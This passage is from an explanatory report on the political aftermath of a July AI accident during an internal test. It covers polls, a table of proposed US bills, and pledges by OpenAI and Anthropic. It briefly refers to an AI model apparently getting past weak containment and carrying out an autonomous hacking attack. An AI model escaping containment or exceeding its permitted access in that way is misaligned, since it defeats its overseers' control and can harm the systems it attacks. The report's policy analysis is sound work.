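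People worry more about other AI dangers than about loss of control. In YouGov's spring poll, 63 per cent were very concerned about deepfakes and 54 per cent about privacy, compared with 18 per cent about the end of the human race. In September, after the news that began in July, Quinnipiac asked people whether they worried more about humans using AI to do harm or about autonomous AI agents. They still chose humans, by 52 to 33 per cent.

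### Bills and voluntary promises

The federal government was intervening in AI before the accident. In June the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from public use, and OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request. An executive order that month created a voluntary scheme that gives officials access to unreleased models for 30 days. Some of these measures were much stronger than anything Congress has passed on AI safety. But Longer Ramblings points out that none of them dealt with the risks of a company's internal use of models, which is how the July accident began. California and New York require companies to report some internal incidents, though it was unclear whether even this one was serious enough to count.

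Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none had become law by 4 December. The table also includes the two July bills and shows how far each proposal would have dealt with an accident during an internal test.

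| Proposal | Distinctive feature | Bearing on the July accident |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ability to shut systems down; incident reports | Compulsory report afterwards; a switch is little use until someone notices |
| Obernolte–Trahan bill, July version | Published safety cases, incident reports, audits | Auditors might have found the weak containment |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan, revised) | No binding federal safety standards | Depends on what the regulator chose to evaluate |
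| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before release | Approval would have come too late, since one model was still unreleased |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for harm to third parties | The closest fit |

The SAFE AI Act would do much of what Klonick wanted, which counts against the fear that hype would displace better remedies. But it is only a draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

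All five proposals have reached only the third of the six stages of response. Four and a half months is too soon to call this a failure. Of the twelve responses to industrial accidents compared earlier, only the one to the Chatsworth rail crash had produced its main rule that quickly, and both chambers of Congress had passed versions of that law before the crash. No AI bill was nearly as far along in July.

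Some companies changed faster than Congress. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to a restricted programme for cyber-defenders, began what it called a thorough review and promised a technical report. Its safety policy may have required more. Platformer notes that the policy requires the company to "halt further development" of any model with critical hacking abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. The definition of "critical" includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Safety experts thought the July attack met that definition. OpenAI did not answer when Platformer asked, and no outsider had the power to make it decide whether the definition had been met.

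The largest change by a company came on 30 November, when Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, so it may not have been a late result of the warnings. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Anthropic can end the delay whenever it wants, just as OpenAI can drop its promises.

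### How the early predictions have done

| Forecaster | When | Prediction | Record by 4 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kobe Yank-Jacobs, in the discussion with Jain | June | A crisis might be what makes AI a leading issue for voters | Open until someone repeats the ranking question |
| "roon", an OpenAI employee | Late July | "The warning shot will not be ignored" | True of the industry and some legislators; most of Engagious's participants had not heard of it |
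| Astral Codex Ten | About 24 July | Politicians may be unusually open to change | Right about proposals; no federal law |
| Longer Ramblings | Late July | The warning will lose force if OpenAI can easily patch the problem | Open |
| Klonick | 29 July | Regulation is "unquestionably coming" | No federal law, but no deadline either |
| Klonick | 29 July | Hype will steer legislators towards the wrong fixes | Partly right about the first bill; a later draft is close to Klonick's own list |

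Nobody in the table gave a probability, and only Klonick named a specific type of law, which could turn out to be the wrong one. The prediction "will not be ignored" is nearly impossible to falsify, because somebody always pays attention. Astral Codex Ten was the most careful, warning at the time that the good news from Washington might have nothing to do with the attack. The first bills appeared so quickly that much of the work on them had probably been done before it.

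The polls do not yet support those who expected people to forget. The most recent survey in Roser's November comparison is an Ipsos poll from 9 to 13 October, in which 17 per cent called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2 per cent "extremely good". That shows strong feelings a month after the resignation, but not whether they were growing or fading. If Quinnipiac repeats its question about human survival in the same words, the result can be compared with September's 73 per cent. A fall would suggest that some of September's worry was temporary. If the figure held, the worry might have existed before July, though nobody had asked about it then.
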